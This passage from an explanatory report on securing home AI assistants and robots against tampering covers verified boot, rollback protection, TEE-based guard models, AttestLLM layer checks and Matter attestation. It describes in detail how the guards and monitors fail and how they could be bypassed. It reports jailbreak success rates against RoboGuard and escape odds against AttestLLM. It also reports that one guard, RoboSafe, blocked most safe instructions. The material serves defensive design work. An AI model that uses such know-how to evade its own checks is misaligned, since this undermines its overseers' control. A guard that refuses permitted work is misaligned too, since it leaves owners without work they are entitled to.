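The three levels of hashes take up 8,257 blocks, or about 32 MiB, which adds less than 1% to the size of the model. The hash of the single top block is the root hash. It is 32 bytes long, and the maker puts it in the signed list.

Suppose the man changes one weight in block 700,000 of the model, counting from zero. When the assistant next reads that block, the kernel hashes it and looks up the expected hash, which is entry 96 of first-level block 5,468 (because 5,468 × 128 + 96 = 700,000). The hashes don't match, so the read fails.

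He could replace entry 96 with the new hash, but that changes block 5,468, whose hash is entry 92 of second-level block 42. If he corrects that entry too, block 42 no longer matches entry 42 of the top block. If he corrects the top block, the root hash changes and no longer matches the signed list, and he can't sign a new list. The system detects his change with four hash calculations instead of more than a million. The root hash must come from a source the system already trusts, because "there is no other authenticity beyond this point", according to a copy of the Linux documentation kept by gem5.

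This check happens when the system reads the file. Once the weights are in working memory, the tree no longer protects them, and someone who controls the running operating system could change them there. Verified boot makes that control harder to get, but someone can still get it through a flaw in the maker's own software.

A mismatch doesn't prove tampering. Storage chips wear out, and one faulty bit causes a mismatch just as one edited weight does. If the assistant refuses to start after a mismatch, an ageing chip can leave the household without it. A second signed copy of the model would let the system repair itself, but would take up another 4 GiB of storage. The robot's arm should come to a safe stop whatever happens to the model.

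### Old versions with valid signatures

A signature stays valid after someone finds a flaw in the software. If version 3 of the hub's software has a flaw that lets anyone take control of the hub, and version 4 fixes it, the man can reinstall version 3. Version 3 will pass every check because the maker signed it. The Android Open Source Project warns in its documentation that an attacker who gets in this way can also turn off updates and keep control permanently.

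Rollback protection prevents this with a number that only goes up. The maker gives each part of the software a rollback index and raises it when a new version repairs a security flaw. The device records the highest index it has accepted so far. The Android Open Source Project states the rule in one line, for every part n:

accept only if rollback_index[n] ≥ stored_rollback_index[n]

If the stored numbers for the guard, the rules and the weights are 7, 12 and 4, the hub rejects a package numbered 6, 12 and 4, because its guard is out of date.

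Many Android devices keep two copies of the system and update the one not in use. The Android Open Source Project's *Boot flow* recommends starting the new copy, marking it as successful, and only then raising the stored numbers. Suppose the old copy has the numbers 42 and 101 and the new one has 43 and 103. If the device stored the new numbers immediately and the new copy then failed to start, the device couldn't return to the old copy, because its numbers are lower than the stored ones.

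The stored numbers also need protection, or the man could set them back. U-Boot can keep them in a special area of the storage chip, controlled by a small secure operating system that runs in the processor's trusted execution environment. XDA Developers' *Android Oreo’s rollback protection required on phones launching with Android Pie* quotes Google's compatibility rules, which require rollback protection for Android's own partitions but only recommend it for other components with their own permanent firmware. A robot built to the same standard could therefore reject an old operating system but still accept old firmware in its motor controller.

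Rollback protection also stops honest owners from returning to an earlier version they prefer. When Energize Lab removed long-term memory from its toys, some owners would probably have gone back to the earlier version if they could. A maker can reduce this problem by raising the rollback index only for security repairs, so that owners can still undo ordinary updates.

### Android's colours and the owner's own key

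Android phones show how a device can accept software from its owner without hiding the fact. A phone is either locked, which means that it runs only software with an accepted signature, or unlocked. *Boot flow* recommends the following warnings at start-up:

| State | When it applies | Warning on the screen | What the phone does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Locked, maker's key | None | Starts |
| Yellow | Locked, owner's key | A different operating system is loading | Starts after ten seconds |
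| Orange | Unlocked | Nobody can guarantee that the software is intact | Starts after ten seconds |
| Red, damaged | Android is present, but a block fails its check | The device is corrupt | Starts if the user presses a button, otherwise switches off |
| Red, nothing valid | No valid operating system | The device will not start | Switches off |

The yellow screen also displays the first eight digits of the hash of the owner's key, so someone who knows the correct digits can spot a different key. In most of these states the phone still starts, so a home AI system that copied the scheme exactly would warn people about altered rules but still run them.

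In the yellow state, the owner has installed her own public key. Android Open Source Project's *Device state* says that setting or clearing the key must require physical confirmation on the device, and that only the end user may set it, not the factory or any dealer in between. The phone should then accept software signed with either the maker's key or the owner's, and display the warning at every start. Google's Pixel phones support this.

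The arrangement suits a second-hand device better than a single permanent key does. If the man buys a hub that shows yellow, he knows that somebody before him installed a key. He can unlock the hub, clear the key, reinstall the maker's software and lock it again. Locking or unlocking the hub erases the user data, so none of the family's files stay on it. According to Android's documentation, buyers of used development phones are expected to lock them this way. If no warning appears afterwards, the buyer can be confident that the phone is running its maker's software.

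Unlocked devices give their holders much more freedom, though how much depends on the manufacturer. On phones with Qualcomm processors, the user can write to the phone's partitions only if the bootloader is unlocked, according to *Qualcomm's Chain of Trust* from LineageOS, a version of Android maintained by volunteers. On some makers' phones, an unlocked bootloader will also start an unsigned system straight from memory.

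A speaker has no screen, so it would need a spoken warning or a coloured light. The bigger problem is that the warning appears at start-up, when the man's niece probably isn't there. The bootloader also passes the state to the operating system, so the assistant could switch off remote unlocking whenever the state isn't green. But in the yellow state the owner has chosen the operating system, which may ignore or misreport the state it receives. Reporting the state reliably to outsiders requires attestation.

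If the man holds an owner's key, verified boot protects his assistant from burglars, previous tenants and malicious software, but not from him. Without the key, it also protects the assistant from him, and he depends on the maker for every repair. Whether owners should hold such keys is a legal and political question as well as a technical one.

### Robots already on sale

The best-documented example of good practice is Spot, a four-legged robot that Boston Dynamics sells mainly to industry. Sabouri (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots*, surveyed 130 publications and compared six commercial machines. Spot has signed firmware with hash trees, and each robot has its own cryptographic keys. But Xiaomi's CyberDog came with a publicly known default login, and Ghost Robotics' Vision 60 had a control channel that required no login. Sabouri concludes that the main problem is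 that makers don't apply established methods, rather than a shortage of new ones. The comparison relies on public documents, so some robots may have protections that their makers haven't described.

Mayoral-Vilches (2025) took apart a Unitree G1 humanoid robot for the robot-security company Alias Robotics and reported the results in *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*. He found that every G1 shared one of the keys that encrypt its configuration files, but a second layer of encryption, tied to the individual robot's hardware, withstood more than 500 attempts to undo it. The robot also creates a new password at every start. He rated its security B+ overall, better than the industry average.

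That grade is no reason for confidence in verified boot. Encryption hides a file's contents, while a signature shows who issued it, and the G1's shared key concerns only encryption. Mayoral-Vilches found no hardware security module, a separate chip for protecting keys. He also lists weaknesses in the secure start-up of the G1's main processor, but he drew these from others' published work on it and did not demonstrate them on the robot.

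In August 2026, another researcher, Olivier Laflamme, published a flaw that let someone within Bluetooth range take full control of the G1's EDU version. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., Unitree had corrected its cloud service in July, and on 1 September it released new firmware that reportedly blocks the attack, although Laflamme hadn't checked it. Verified boot wouldn't have stopped the attack, because the robot was running genuine software with a mistake in it. Without rollback protection, a buyer could reinstall the flawed version after the repair.

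The problem was worse in Yarbo's garden robots, which mow lawns, clear snow and cost over $7,000. Security researcher Andreas Makris found that they all had the same root password, which gives complete control of the system. Clubic's *Tondeuse robot piratée* (2026) puts the number of machines at several thousand, while TechRadar's *Attack of the AI lawnmowers?* reports more than 11,000 on a map Makris made. In a test for The Verge, he took control of a 200-pound mower in upstate New York from his home in Germany.

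Owners couldn't permanently change the login. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7414* (2026), a notice from Spain's cybersecurity agency, rates the flaw 9.8 out of 10 in severity and states that users can't change or remove the login. Information Age's *Hacker hijacks robotic lawnmowers across the world* reports that an owner could set a new password, but that the next firmware update restored the old one.

Yarbo's co-founder, Kenneth Kohlmann, blamed "historical design choices". The company reset the passwords, gave each machine its own login and closed the remote diagnostic connections, but it kept access for its staff, with tighter controls and a log.

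Signed firmware would not have protected Yarbo's owners. The password was part of the maker's software, so a signature would have certified it, and a strict lock would have stopped a skilled owner from removing it. Owners of locked devices depend on the maker to repair such flaws, and many robot makers are slow to do so. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that in a database of publicly disclosed flaws, launched by a group of robot hackers in December 2026, only 127 of 255 robot entries (about 50%) had a confirmed repair, compared with 90% for AI software.

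### What two standards ask for

ETSI EN 303 645, one of two public standards that apply here, is the European baseline for consumer devices that connect to the internet. It requires passwords to be unique to each device or chosen by the user, which Yarbo's were not. It also requires makers to publish how long they will supply security updates. It recommends, but does not require, verified boot, in which a device checks its software at start-up. If the device detects an unauthorised change, it should alert the user and connect only to what it needs to send the alert. Under this recommendation, the family's assistant would not contact the bank or the lock until someone had dealt with the problem.

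NIST SP 800-193, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, covers computer firmware in general. It recommends that devices be able to protect firmware against unauthorised changes, detect changes that happen anyway, and recover by restoring a genuine copy. Makers of home products are most likely to neglect recovery, which is the ability a wheelchair user needs most when a damaged file has stopped their assistant. Neither standard mentions ethical rules, so a maker could meet both and still leave the guard model and the rules file outside the signed part.

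### How long locks last

Game consoles are the closest thing to a long-term trial of verified boot in the home. Their makers wanted to stop owners from running copied games, and the owners had the hardware, plenty of time and a strong motive to defeat the protection.

Microsoft's first Xbox went on sale in November 2001. By mid-2002, Andrew Huang, then at MIT, had read out a secret key by tapping a connection between two of its chips. Sony's PlayStation 3 had been on sale for about four years when a group called fail0verflow showed in December 2010 that a mistake in Sony's signatures revealed the private signing key. Thirteen months after Nintendo's Switch went on sale, researchers published a flaw in its processor's permanent start-up code, which Nintendo could correct only in newly built consoles. The Xbox 360 had been on sale for almost six years when hobbyists found in 2011 that a precisely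 timed electrical disturbance could make the processor accept altered software. The protection on Microsoft's next console, the Xbox One, went unbroken for considerably longer.

Good locks therefore delayed skilled owners by years, and weaker locks by months. A home robot might attract fewer attackers, since breaking into one doesn't get them free games. But people may keep a $20,000 robot for ten years, and the second or third owner will have it when instructions for opening the lock are easy to find online. AI may also shorten the delay. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that Anthropic's models found a flaw in Caliptra, an open design for a security chip. Its developers have corrected the design, but if a flaw like that is in the circuits, a new design doesn't fix chips already in people's homes.

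The PlayStation 3's history is also a reason to leave owners some freedom. Sony let owners install Linux on the console until April 2010, and fail0verflow argued that this had kept many capable people from attacking the lock. Sony then removed the option, and hackers broke the lock within the year. One case doesn't prove the argument, but hobbyists who can legally run their own software plausibly have less reason to look for flaws that thieves could also use.

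A leaked or recovered signing key does more damage than a physical attack on one machine, because whoever has it can sign software for every unit with the matching fuses. In 2023, criminals who had broken into the computer maker MSI published keys for signing the firmware of dozens of its products. Makers can prepare for a leak by burning the hashes of several keys into each chip and including a fuse to cancel each key. If a device has only one key, there is no other key to replace it.

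Spare keys would also help if the mathematics behind signatures became weaker. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that in December 2026 the US National Security Agency called new discoveries by AI companies a "significant threat" to systems that protect important information. In a joint statement with two other US government bodies, however, the agency found no immediate and widespread threat. A bank can replace its signature method with an update, but a robot may have the old method in its permanent start-up code, so a maker who expects a robot to last ten years should include a newer method from the beginning.

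Signed firmware can also cause problems after the manufacturer closes or stops issuing updates, because the device still rejects software from anyone else. Known flaws then go unfixed, and the rules can't be changed even if they turn out to be harmful. Moxie's owners avoided this only because Embodied issued one last update before its servers closed. A manufacturer could commit in advance to a final update that lets owners install their own keys, or leave a signing key with an independent organization.

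## Locking the ethics module away from the rest of the system

Verified boot checks an assistant's software before it runs, but it doesn't control what happens afterwards. Someone who takes over the running system through a flaw can skip the guard model and send commands straight to the lock. A maker can prevent this by putting the guard model where the rest of the system can't reach it and building a lock that opens only with the guard model's approval.

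### Three requirements

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, introduced what engineers now call a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use a file or device. In the modern wording from a US government catalogue of security controls, reproduced in CSF Tools' *AC-25*, the monitor must be "tamperproof, always invoked, and small enough to be subject to analysis and testing". The catalogue leaves this control out of its standard sets, even the one for high-impact systems, so an agency has to choose to add it. NIST's *general reference monitor concept* extends the idea to "any mechanism that enforces a constraint", which would include a guard that keeps strangers out of a flat.

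For the man's assistant, "always invoked" means the guard must approve every command to open the door or move the robot's arm, because even a flawless guard is useless if the assistant can skip it. "Tamperproof" means he can't change the guard or its rules. "Small enough" means a few people could read the whole program and test how it handles every kind of request. A guard with millions of lines of code would probably contain a mistake that let him alter it.

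| Where the rule about strangers applies | Always consulted? | Protected from the new owner? | Small enough to check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence in the instruction file | No, the model may ignore it | No | No, because a large model interprets it |
| Guard model on the main computer | Only if the program around it asks | Only if start-up checks cover it | No |
| Short rule checker in a TEE | Yes, if the lock demands its approval | Yes, unless the TEE has a flaw | Yes |
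| Short rule checker on its own chip | Yes, if the lock demands its approval | Yes, unless he replaces parts | Yes |

### One command allowed, one refused

The maker could put the guard on its own chip, give it a private key, and store the matching public key in the front door lock. The assistant could then propose actions, but only the guard could sign an approval. A trusted execution environment (TEE) would be cheaper than a separate chip because it shares the main processor.

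At six in the evening the man's sister rings the bell, and he asks the assistant to let her in.

1. The assistant asks the lock to open. The lock replies with a random number that it will accept only once, such as 48213.
2. The assistant passes the command and the number to the guard.
3. The guard looks up the facts its rules require. An adult is at home and the camera shows a known face, so the rules allow the door to open.
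4. The guard signs an approval that is valid for ten seconds:

approval = Sign(guard's private key, hash("open front door", 48213, expiry time))

5. The lock checks the signature, the number and the time. All three are correct, so it opens once.

The next afternoon the man's niece is alone and a stranger asks to come in. The altered assistant forwards his request, but the guard has no record of an adult at home, so it does not sign an approval. The assistant can still send the lock an unsigned command, or attach the approval from the evening before. The lock rejects the unsigned command, and it rejects the old approval because it contains the wrong number.

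The man can now delete the instruction file, retrain the model or replace it, and the door still won't open for the stranger. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) calls this technique runtime shielding and says it works regardless of how developers trained the main controller. That matters most when an owner changes models. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a review of AI for robots, reports that models tested with a system called ROSClaw differed by up to 4.8-fold in how often they proposed actions outside its rules.

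### A guard for motors

A lock needs one decision, but a motor needs new commands many times a second. Hasan (2019), in *Protecting Actuators in Safety-Critical IoT Systems from Control Spoofing Attacks*, built a guard called Contego-TEE for a small rover that follows a line on the floor. The rover's computer ran ordinary Linux next to a protected area created by TrustZone, the TEE in many Arm processors. Before a command reached the motors, a checker in the protected area worked out from the line sensor what the command should have been:

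reading below −2,500: turn right

reading above 2,500: turn left

anything in between: go forward

If the command didn't match, the checker sent the correct one instead. Hasan then planted malicious code that switched off one of the motors, and the rover kept following its line only when the checker was running. The checker also limited how many commands the program could send in each 200-millisecond cycle, so a burst of requests for more speed had no effect.

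In 10,000 trials, checking added about 20 milliseconds on average and 43 at most. Hasan concludes that the method suits controllers that issue commands up to 15 times a second. Faster machines may not have time to check every command. SCATE, a system described in *You Can't Always Check What You Wanted* (2023), checks a random selection when time runs short. If it checks two commands out of three, a single false command among them goes unchecked a third of the time. A rover can correct its course in the next cycle, but a lock that skipped a third of its checks would soon let in someone it should keep out.

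Contego-TEE is also vulnerable after a sale because the code that intercepts commands and passes them to its protected checker is part of the ordinary Linux kernel. A new owner who can install his own kernel could leave that code out and send the motors any command unchecked. Hasan assumes that attackers have no physical access to the robot, but a buyer always does. The lock in the example avoids this problem because it requires a signature itself. A motor controller would have to do the same, but a simple one can't check signatures fast enough, so the maker might need to wire the guard's chip between the computer and the motors.

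### Why a language model doesn't fit

The rover's rules fit in three lines, but recognising a stranger takes a vision model, and judging whether an unusual request is harmful may take a language model. *AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) puts TrustZone's protected memory at 10 to 32 MB. A compressed model with 8 billion weights needs about 4,000 MB, which is 125 to 400 times as much. Even a guard model with 1 billion weights needs about 500 MB at four bits per weight.

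The TEE can load the model in pieces, running each one before loading the next. Zhang and colleagues tested this on models of several sizes and found that it increased the time per token by an average of 473% with four-bit weights and 626% with eight-bit weights. At the four-bit average, an answer that normally takes two seconds would take more than eleven.

A maker can also keep the large model outside and put only short rules inside. *LabGuard* (2026) turns written laboratory rules into small monitors that check each action before a robot carries it out. In one example, the monitor blocks a transfer that would mix hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient in bleach. The family's rule about strangers could be translated the same way, and it would take a few lines and fit easily into 10 MB. The monitor would still depend on larger models outside to identify who is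 at the door.

### Checking the model from inside

AttestLLM leaves the language model in ordinary memory and uses the trusted execution environment (TEE) to check that it is still the maker's model. Zhang and colleagues designed it for device makers who want only authorised models to run on their hardware. They name resellers as possible attackers, because a reseller has access to the device and could replace its model with one that breaks the maker's safety and ethical standards. A private buyer has the same access to the device.

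The check relies on hidden marks, or watermarks, in the model. A language model is a stack of layers, each of which transforms the numbers it receives from the layer below. Before the sale, the maker runs 64 secret sample texts through the model. It then adjusts each layer slightly until the layer's output, multiplied by a secret table of numbers, gives a secret code. The adjustment makes this sum as small as possible:

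error in the code + α × (change in the layer's weights)²

The constant α, set to 0.001, penalises large changes so the model keeps working as before. The codes average 20 bits per layer, with more bits in the layers that tolerate changes best. In tests on six models with 1 to 15 billion weights, the watermarks reduced accuracy by 0.15% or less on average.

After every 100 tokens the model writes, a timer in the TEE starts a round of checks. The TEE picks a few layers at random and copies them into a protected area, which Zhang and colleagues enlarged to 512 MB using a hypervisor, a program that runs beneath the operating system. It feeds each layer its stored inputs and decodes the result. If a single bit is wrong, or the layers don't arrive in time, AttestLLM stops the model. The hypervisor also monitors the model's memory, so that nobody can submit the genuine layers for checking while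 running others. The checks and monitoring made the models 8 to 9% slower on average and increased energy use by about 7%.

Since each round covers only some of the layers, an altered model can pass by luck. If N is the number of layers, t the number altered, k the number checked per round and r the number of rounds, then:

chance of escaping = [C(N − t, k) / C(N, k)]^r

Suppose the man alters 4 of 32 layers and each round checks 4 at random. There are 35,960 ways to choose 4 layers from 32, and 20,475 of them include only unaltered layers. His chance of escaping one round is therefore 20,475 / 35,960, or about 0.57. His chance of escaping all ten of ten rounds is about 0.004, or one in 280.

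The checks suit a long conversation, since ten rounds take 1,000 tokens, but a command to open the door may take fewer than 100 and could reach the lock before the first round. A change to a single layer is also harder to catch, with a 0.88 chance of escaping each round and a 0.26 chance of escaping all ten. By contrast, when Zhang and colleagues retrained a Llama model by updating all its weights, every layer failed the check. For a lock, it would be safer if the guard signed nothing until the TEE had checked every layer since the last restart.

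The calculation depends on the operating system giving the hypervisor the correct location of the weights in memory, which Zhang and colleagues assume it will. If the new owner can install his own operating system, it could give a false location, and the layers that pass the check may not be the ones in use. AttestLLM therefore needs start-up checks that keep unapproved operating systems out.

Even when AttestLLM works, it confirms only where the weights came from. The man can still delete the rule about strangers from the instruction file without changing the weights. AttestLLM would also block a more careful model, because its main purpose is to protect the maker's intellectual property. That purpose is typical of the field. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 publications and finds that half of the proposed defences protect intellectual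 property, although only about a quarter of the attack papers concern it. It also reports that isolating a model makes attacks harder, but that researchers have bypassed such isolation many times.

### RoboGuard and its successors

Some guards need a language model because fixed rules can't cover every situation, but people can persuade a language model to break its rules. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, a guard for robots that addresses this problem by dividing the work between a language model and a short logical check.

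The robot's designer first writes a few general rules. The tests used three: respect privacy, don't physically harm anyone, and avoid hazardous areas. As the robot moves, it builds a map of places and objects. RoboGuard's language model uses the rules and the map to write exact conditions, such as "never enter region 4", in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. The model never receives the user's request, so a visitor can't persuade it that a rule doesn't apply.

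The logical check then goes through the robot's plan step by step. If the plan meets the conditions, the robot carries it out, and if not, RoboGuard replaces it with one that does. Ravichandran and colleagues prove that this check never passes a plan that violates the conditions. The proof doesn't cover whether the language model wrote the right conditions, and the failures they observed came from that step. In some tests, for example, the model had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool.

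The tests used 70 harmful requests, such as one to block an emergency exit, in three kinds of simulated surroundings. RoboPAIR, a program that searches for persuasive wording, got the unguarded robot to accept unsafe plans in 92.3% of cases. RoboGuard reduced this to 2.3%, or 5.2% when RoboPAIR also had access to RoboGuard's map and conditions. On a real wheeled robot, the rate fell from 100% to zero. RoboGuard didn't block any safe tasks.

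Later tests by other researchers were less favourable to RoboGuard. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared six guards in a household simulator, with the 2024 model GPT-4o planning the actions. RoboGuard failed to intervene in 82% of attacks, and 23.9% of attacks ended in harm, compared with 47.7% without a guard. *When the World Is the Test Suite* reports that, on another benchmark, RoboGuard cut RoboPAIR's success rate from 81% to 31%, but requests that described a harmful act in innocent words still succeeded 94% of the time. The gap between these results and the original ones is probably due in part to the tasks, since the original tests mostly involved a robot finding its way around buildings, and household tasks offer many more ways to do harm.

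Stricter guards can make a robot useless. RoboSafe, the most protective of the six guards that Wang and colleagues tested, let only 5.8% of attacks end in harm, but it also blocked 91% of safe instructions, so few owners would leave it on for long.

A newer guard by Zhu and colleagues seems to avoid this trade-off. *When the World Is the Test Suite* reports that on 92 simulated tasks the guard lowered the rate of harm from 11.2% to zero for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and from 61.2% to 12.7% for GPT-6 Luna, while the robots completed more tasks safely than before. Independent tests may again find worse results.

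In these experiments the attackers could change only what they told the robot. RoboGuard's designer writes its rules in advance as text, and whoever controls the computer later can rewrite them. To protect RoboGuard from the man, a maker would have to protect its rules, map and language model. The logical check could fit in TrustZone's memory, but the language model is too large. The maker could run that model on its own servers, but RoboGuard would then depend on a connection the man can cut.

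### Failing closed or failing open

Vanderelst and Winfield's 2016 preprint and Winfield's 2018 article both describe a robot that connects to a secure server to confirm that its ethical rules are genuine, but they differ on what happens if the check fails. In the preprint, a failed check disables the robot (it fails closed), whereas in the article a failed check disables only the ethical rules and the robot carries on without them (it fails open). Neither text gives a reason for the choice.

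Failing open makes sense for the robot in the shell game. It couldn't mislead anyone without its Ethical Layer, so it was safer with no ethical rules than with reversed ones.

A home assistant is different, because its rules mostly stop it from using abilities it would have anyway. With the guard switched off, the lock, the payment account and the arm still work. If the system fails open, the man can remove every limit by unplugging his router. The lock in the earlier example fails closed, since it stays shut unless it receives an approval. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 paper by computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, recommends this approach under the name "fail-safe defaults", which means basing access on permission rather than exclusion.

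But failing closed can harm people who haven't tampered with anything. If the server or the home's internet connection is down 0.5% of the time, an assistant that needs both stops for about 44 hours a year. If the maker goes bankrupt, the assistant stops for good unless someone steps in, as Moxie's former engineers did. A local guard avoids both problems, though it can still break down.

Stopping isn't always safe either. Hasan distinguishes between ignoring a bad command, which leaves the motor following the last good one, and replacing it with a safe command. Ignoring is enough for an alarm that shouldn't sound, but a drone that ignores commands for too long may crash. Stopping a home robot when its guard fails could also be dangerous if the robot is holding a pan of hot soup.

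A maker therefore has to choose a response for each ability. For the man's flat, this might be:

| Ability | If the guard doesn't respond |
|---|---|
| Opening the door from inside | Always works by hand |
| Opening the door from outside | Needs a key or a code |
| Payments | Stop |
| Robot's arm | Slowly puts down what it is holding, then stops |
| Answering questions | Continues |

A maker that uses a server check can also let each successful check remain valid for a set period. If that period is seven days, the household won't notice a short outage, but someone who disconnects the system can use whatever they have altered for up to seven days. The maker could reasonably allow that long for the robot's speech and much less for its control of the front door.

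### False facts and replaced parts

A guard that nobody can alter still depends on outside information. If the man lists the stranger as a known visitor, the guard will sign the approval. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge the same dependence in RoboGuard, which creates no rule against colliding with a person until that person appears on its map. A false map therefore makes it fail.

The maker could wire the door camera directly to the guard's chip so that the assistant's software couldn't change the picture, but the man could still hold a photograph in front of the lens. Giving the guard more information doesn't always help either. Wang and colleagues found that a guard called Llama Guard missed 44% of attacks when it had only the text of the robot's plan, and 66% when it also had the robot's camera image. They suggest that the image, which mostly showed harmless household objects,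 drew attention away from the dangerous request.

The guard can also misjudge an action even when its information is correct. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a theoretical study of such guards, points out that classical theory assumes a guard can tell for certain whether an action breaks a rule. Whether a visitor counts as a stranger is a judgement, and a guard that judges wrongly will still sign the approval. The study also notes that some effects are irreversible. If a door is unlocked by mistake, the system can lock it again, but the visitor may already be inside.

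An approval can also become out of date while the robot is moving. The guard may allow the arm to swing across an empty kitchen just before a child runs in. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested a separate layer that monitors actions as they happen and can interrupt them. In 1,000 simulated trials, it intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions. When conditions changed during an action, the unprotected robot always continued unsafely, while the monitored one did so in 22.2% of cases. A guard modelled on RoboGuard was just as good at blocking actions in advance, but detected none of the problems that arose later. Operators can change the layer's policies without modifying the robot's model, which Qin and colleagues consider an advantage. After a sale, however, the new owner can use this to weaken the policies unless the maker protects them too.

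Finally, the man can replace the hardware that the guard controls. If he fits a motor controller that accepts any command, the motors no longer need the guard's approval, even though its chip and private key are intact. He could likewise replace the front door lock with an ordinary smart lock. The maker could design the robot to reject unfamiliar boards, but this would also stop an honest repairer, and the man could replace the part that checks them. Weak motors offer better protection, because no controller can make them push harder than their construction allows. A payment limit is safer still if the bank requires the guard's signature, since no board he buys will contain the guard's private key.

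## Attestation: proving to others what the system runs

If the guard runs on its own chip and signs every approval, the front door lock can reject commands that never went through the guard. But a valid signature shows only that some program used the guard's key. If the man finds a flaw that lets him load his own program onto the chip, that program can sign an approval for anyone, and the lock will open. The lock can't detect this unless it can check which software used the key.

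Attestation gives it that information through a statement, signed by the hardware, about the software a device is running. The verifier is the party that checks the statement and decides whether to trust the device. The lock in the man's flat could be the verifier, and so could a bank or a visitor's phone.

### The exchange between the lock and the hub

Suppose the assistant runs on a hub whose processor received a private attestation key at the factory. The processor can sign with this key, but no software on the hub can read it. The hub also carries a certificate, signed by its maker, for the matching public key. The lock stores the maker's public key and a list of approved software versions. When the man asks the assistant to let a neighbour in, this happens:

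1. The lock sends the hub a single-use random number, like the one in the guard's approvals. Engineers call it a nonce.
2. The hub's hardware looks up its record of everything the hub has loaded since the power came on. Each time a new piece of software loads, the hardware mixes the hash of that piece into the record:

   new record = hash(old record, hash(next piece))

   The pieces include the operating system, the guard, the maker's rules and the root hash of the model's weights. The final record is the measurement.
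3. The hardware signs the measurement together with the nonce:

   proof = Sign(attestation key, hash(nonce, measurement))

4. The lock checks that the maker signed the hub's certificate, that the hub's key signed the proof, that the nonce is the one it has just sent, and that the measurement is on its list.
5. If all four checks succeed, the lock accepts the command.

The hardware has to measure the software, because altered software could report a false hash. Software can add to the record of measurements but can't remove anything from it, and only a restart clears it.

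As with the guard's approvals, the nonce stops the man from reusing an answer from before he altered the hub.

A lock's maker might program these responses:

| What the lock receives | Likely reason | What the lock does |
|---|---|---|
| Valid proof, approved version | The hub is unaltered | Opens |
| Valid signature, unknown measurement | Someone altered the hub, or the lock's list is out of date | Stays shut, fetches a new list and notifies the owner |
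| Valid signature, old nonce | Someone is replaying an earlier answer | Stays shut and sends a new nonce |
| Valid proof, outdated version | The hub missed an update | Opens for 14 days after the update came out, then stays shut |
| Nothing within five seconds | A fault, a lost connection or a hub that can't attest | Tries once more, then stays shut |

In every case the key, the keypad and the inside handle should still work. An unknown measurement is the difficult case, because the lock can't distinguish a tampered hub from one whose owner installed an official update before its measurement reached the lock's list. The hub's maker can avoid this problem by publishing each new measurement before it releases the update.

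A list of approved hashes can't cover the family's own rules, because every household's rules file has a different hash. If the maker offers these rules as switches with fixed meanings, the hub could leave the file out of the measurement and have its approved software report the switch settings instead, for example that "don't open to strangers while a child is alone" is on. The lock could then reject commands to open from a hub where that switch is off.

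Like verified boot, attestation doesn't detect someone taking over a program that is already running. Repeated checks of a model's weights, like those AttestLLM makes, can narrow this gap, but they don't cover the rest of the software.

### What a Matter certificate shows

Many homes already have a form of attestation. Matter, a standard that lets smart-home devices from different companies work together, requires every certified model to carry an attestation certificate. In *An Analysis of Matter IoT Security Against International Standards and Regulatory Framework*, Losty and Mandalari counted 3,856 certified models in early 2026.

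When someone adds a device to the home, the phone, speaker or hub used to add it, called the commissioner, runs the check. According to Matter Handbook's *Attestation*, the commissioner sends a 32-byte nonce, and the new device signs a reply with a private key that no other device has. The commissioner then follows a chain of certificates from the device up to an authority approved by the Connectivity Standards Alliance, which owns the standard. It also checks the Alliance's signed declaration that this type of product passed its tests.

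The device's certificate identifies the maker and the type of product, but not the software. The Connectivity Standards Alliance's *Matter 1.0 Core Specification* (2022) lists the certificate's fields, which include a serial number, a public key, a vendor number and a product number, but no hash of any program. The maker may set the certificate to expire at the last second of the year 9999, so in practice it never expires. Even if a certificate issued at the factory did describe the software, the first update would make that description out of date.

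A device can send hashes of its software in a separate part of the reply, which Matter Handbook calls "Firmware Information". Makers may leave this part out. If a device sends it, a commissioner that supports the comparison checks the hashes against the Alliance's public ledger of certified products. Two speakers can therefore both pass attestation even if only one has given any evidence about its software. The examples of what the hashes might cover are the operating system, the file system and the bootloader, so a maker could send hashes of all three without covering the guard or the rules.

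The check also happens only during set-up, so if the man alters the hub after adding it, the hub stays on the network. Set-up can even go ahead without the ledger. Losty and Mandalari report that when the commissioner is offline, Apple Home, Google Home and SmartThings show a generic warning, while Alexa shows a more specific one.

For the man's front door, the bigger problem is that the assistant's hub checks the lock when he connects them, but the lock doesn't check the hub. Version 1.4.2 of the Matter standard, which CNX Software's *Matter 1.4.2 adds support for WiFi only provisioning for cheaper devices* (2025) covered in August 2025, partly closes this gap. Matter calls a system that is allowed to control a device, such as Google Home or Alexa, an "admin". The Connectivity Standards Alliance's *Matter 1.4.2* explains that one controller can now verify that the other admins on a device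 really come from the companies they name. The aim, according to an interview in matter-smarthome's *Matter 1.4.2 is released*, is to catch "some imposter pretending to be Google Home". A genuine hub whose rule about strangers has been deleted would still pass, because it does come from the company it names.

Matter therefore provides most of what the lock would need, including nonces, unique keys and a public list. A future version could require the firmware hashes, extend them to the guard and let the lock request them. Matter's developers would also have to decide how small projects get onto the list. Losty and Mandalari put the cost of certification at $7,000 for membership and $10,000 to $14,000 for testing, which is a lot for volunteers who write a free home agent.

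### Proof that a guard ran

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) applied attestation to the guard itself in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*. They considered a person chatting online with someone else's agent. The agent's operator claims to use a guard, but the person can't check this, and the operator doesn't want to publish the agent's instructions.

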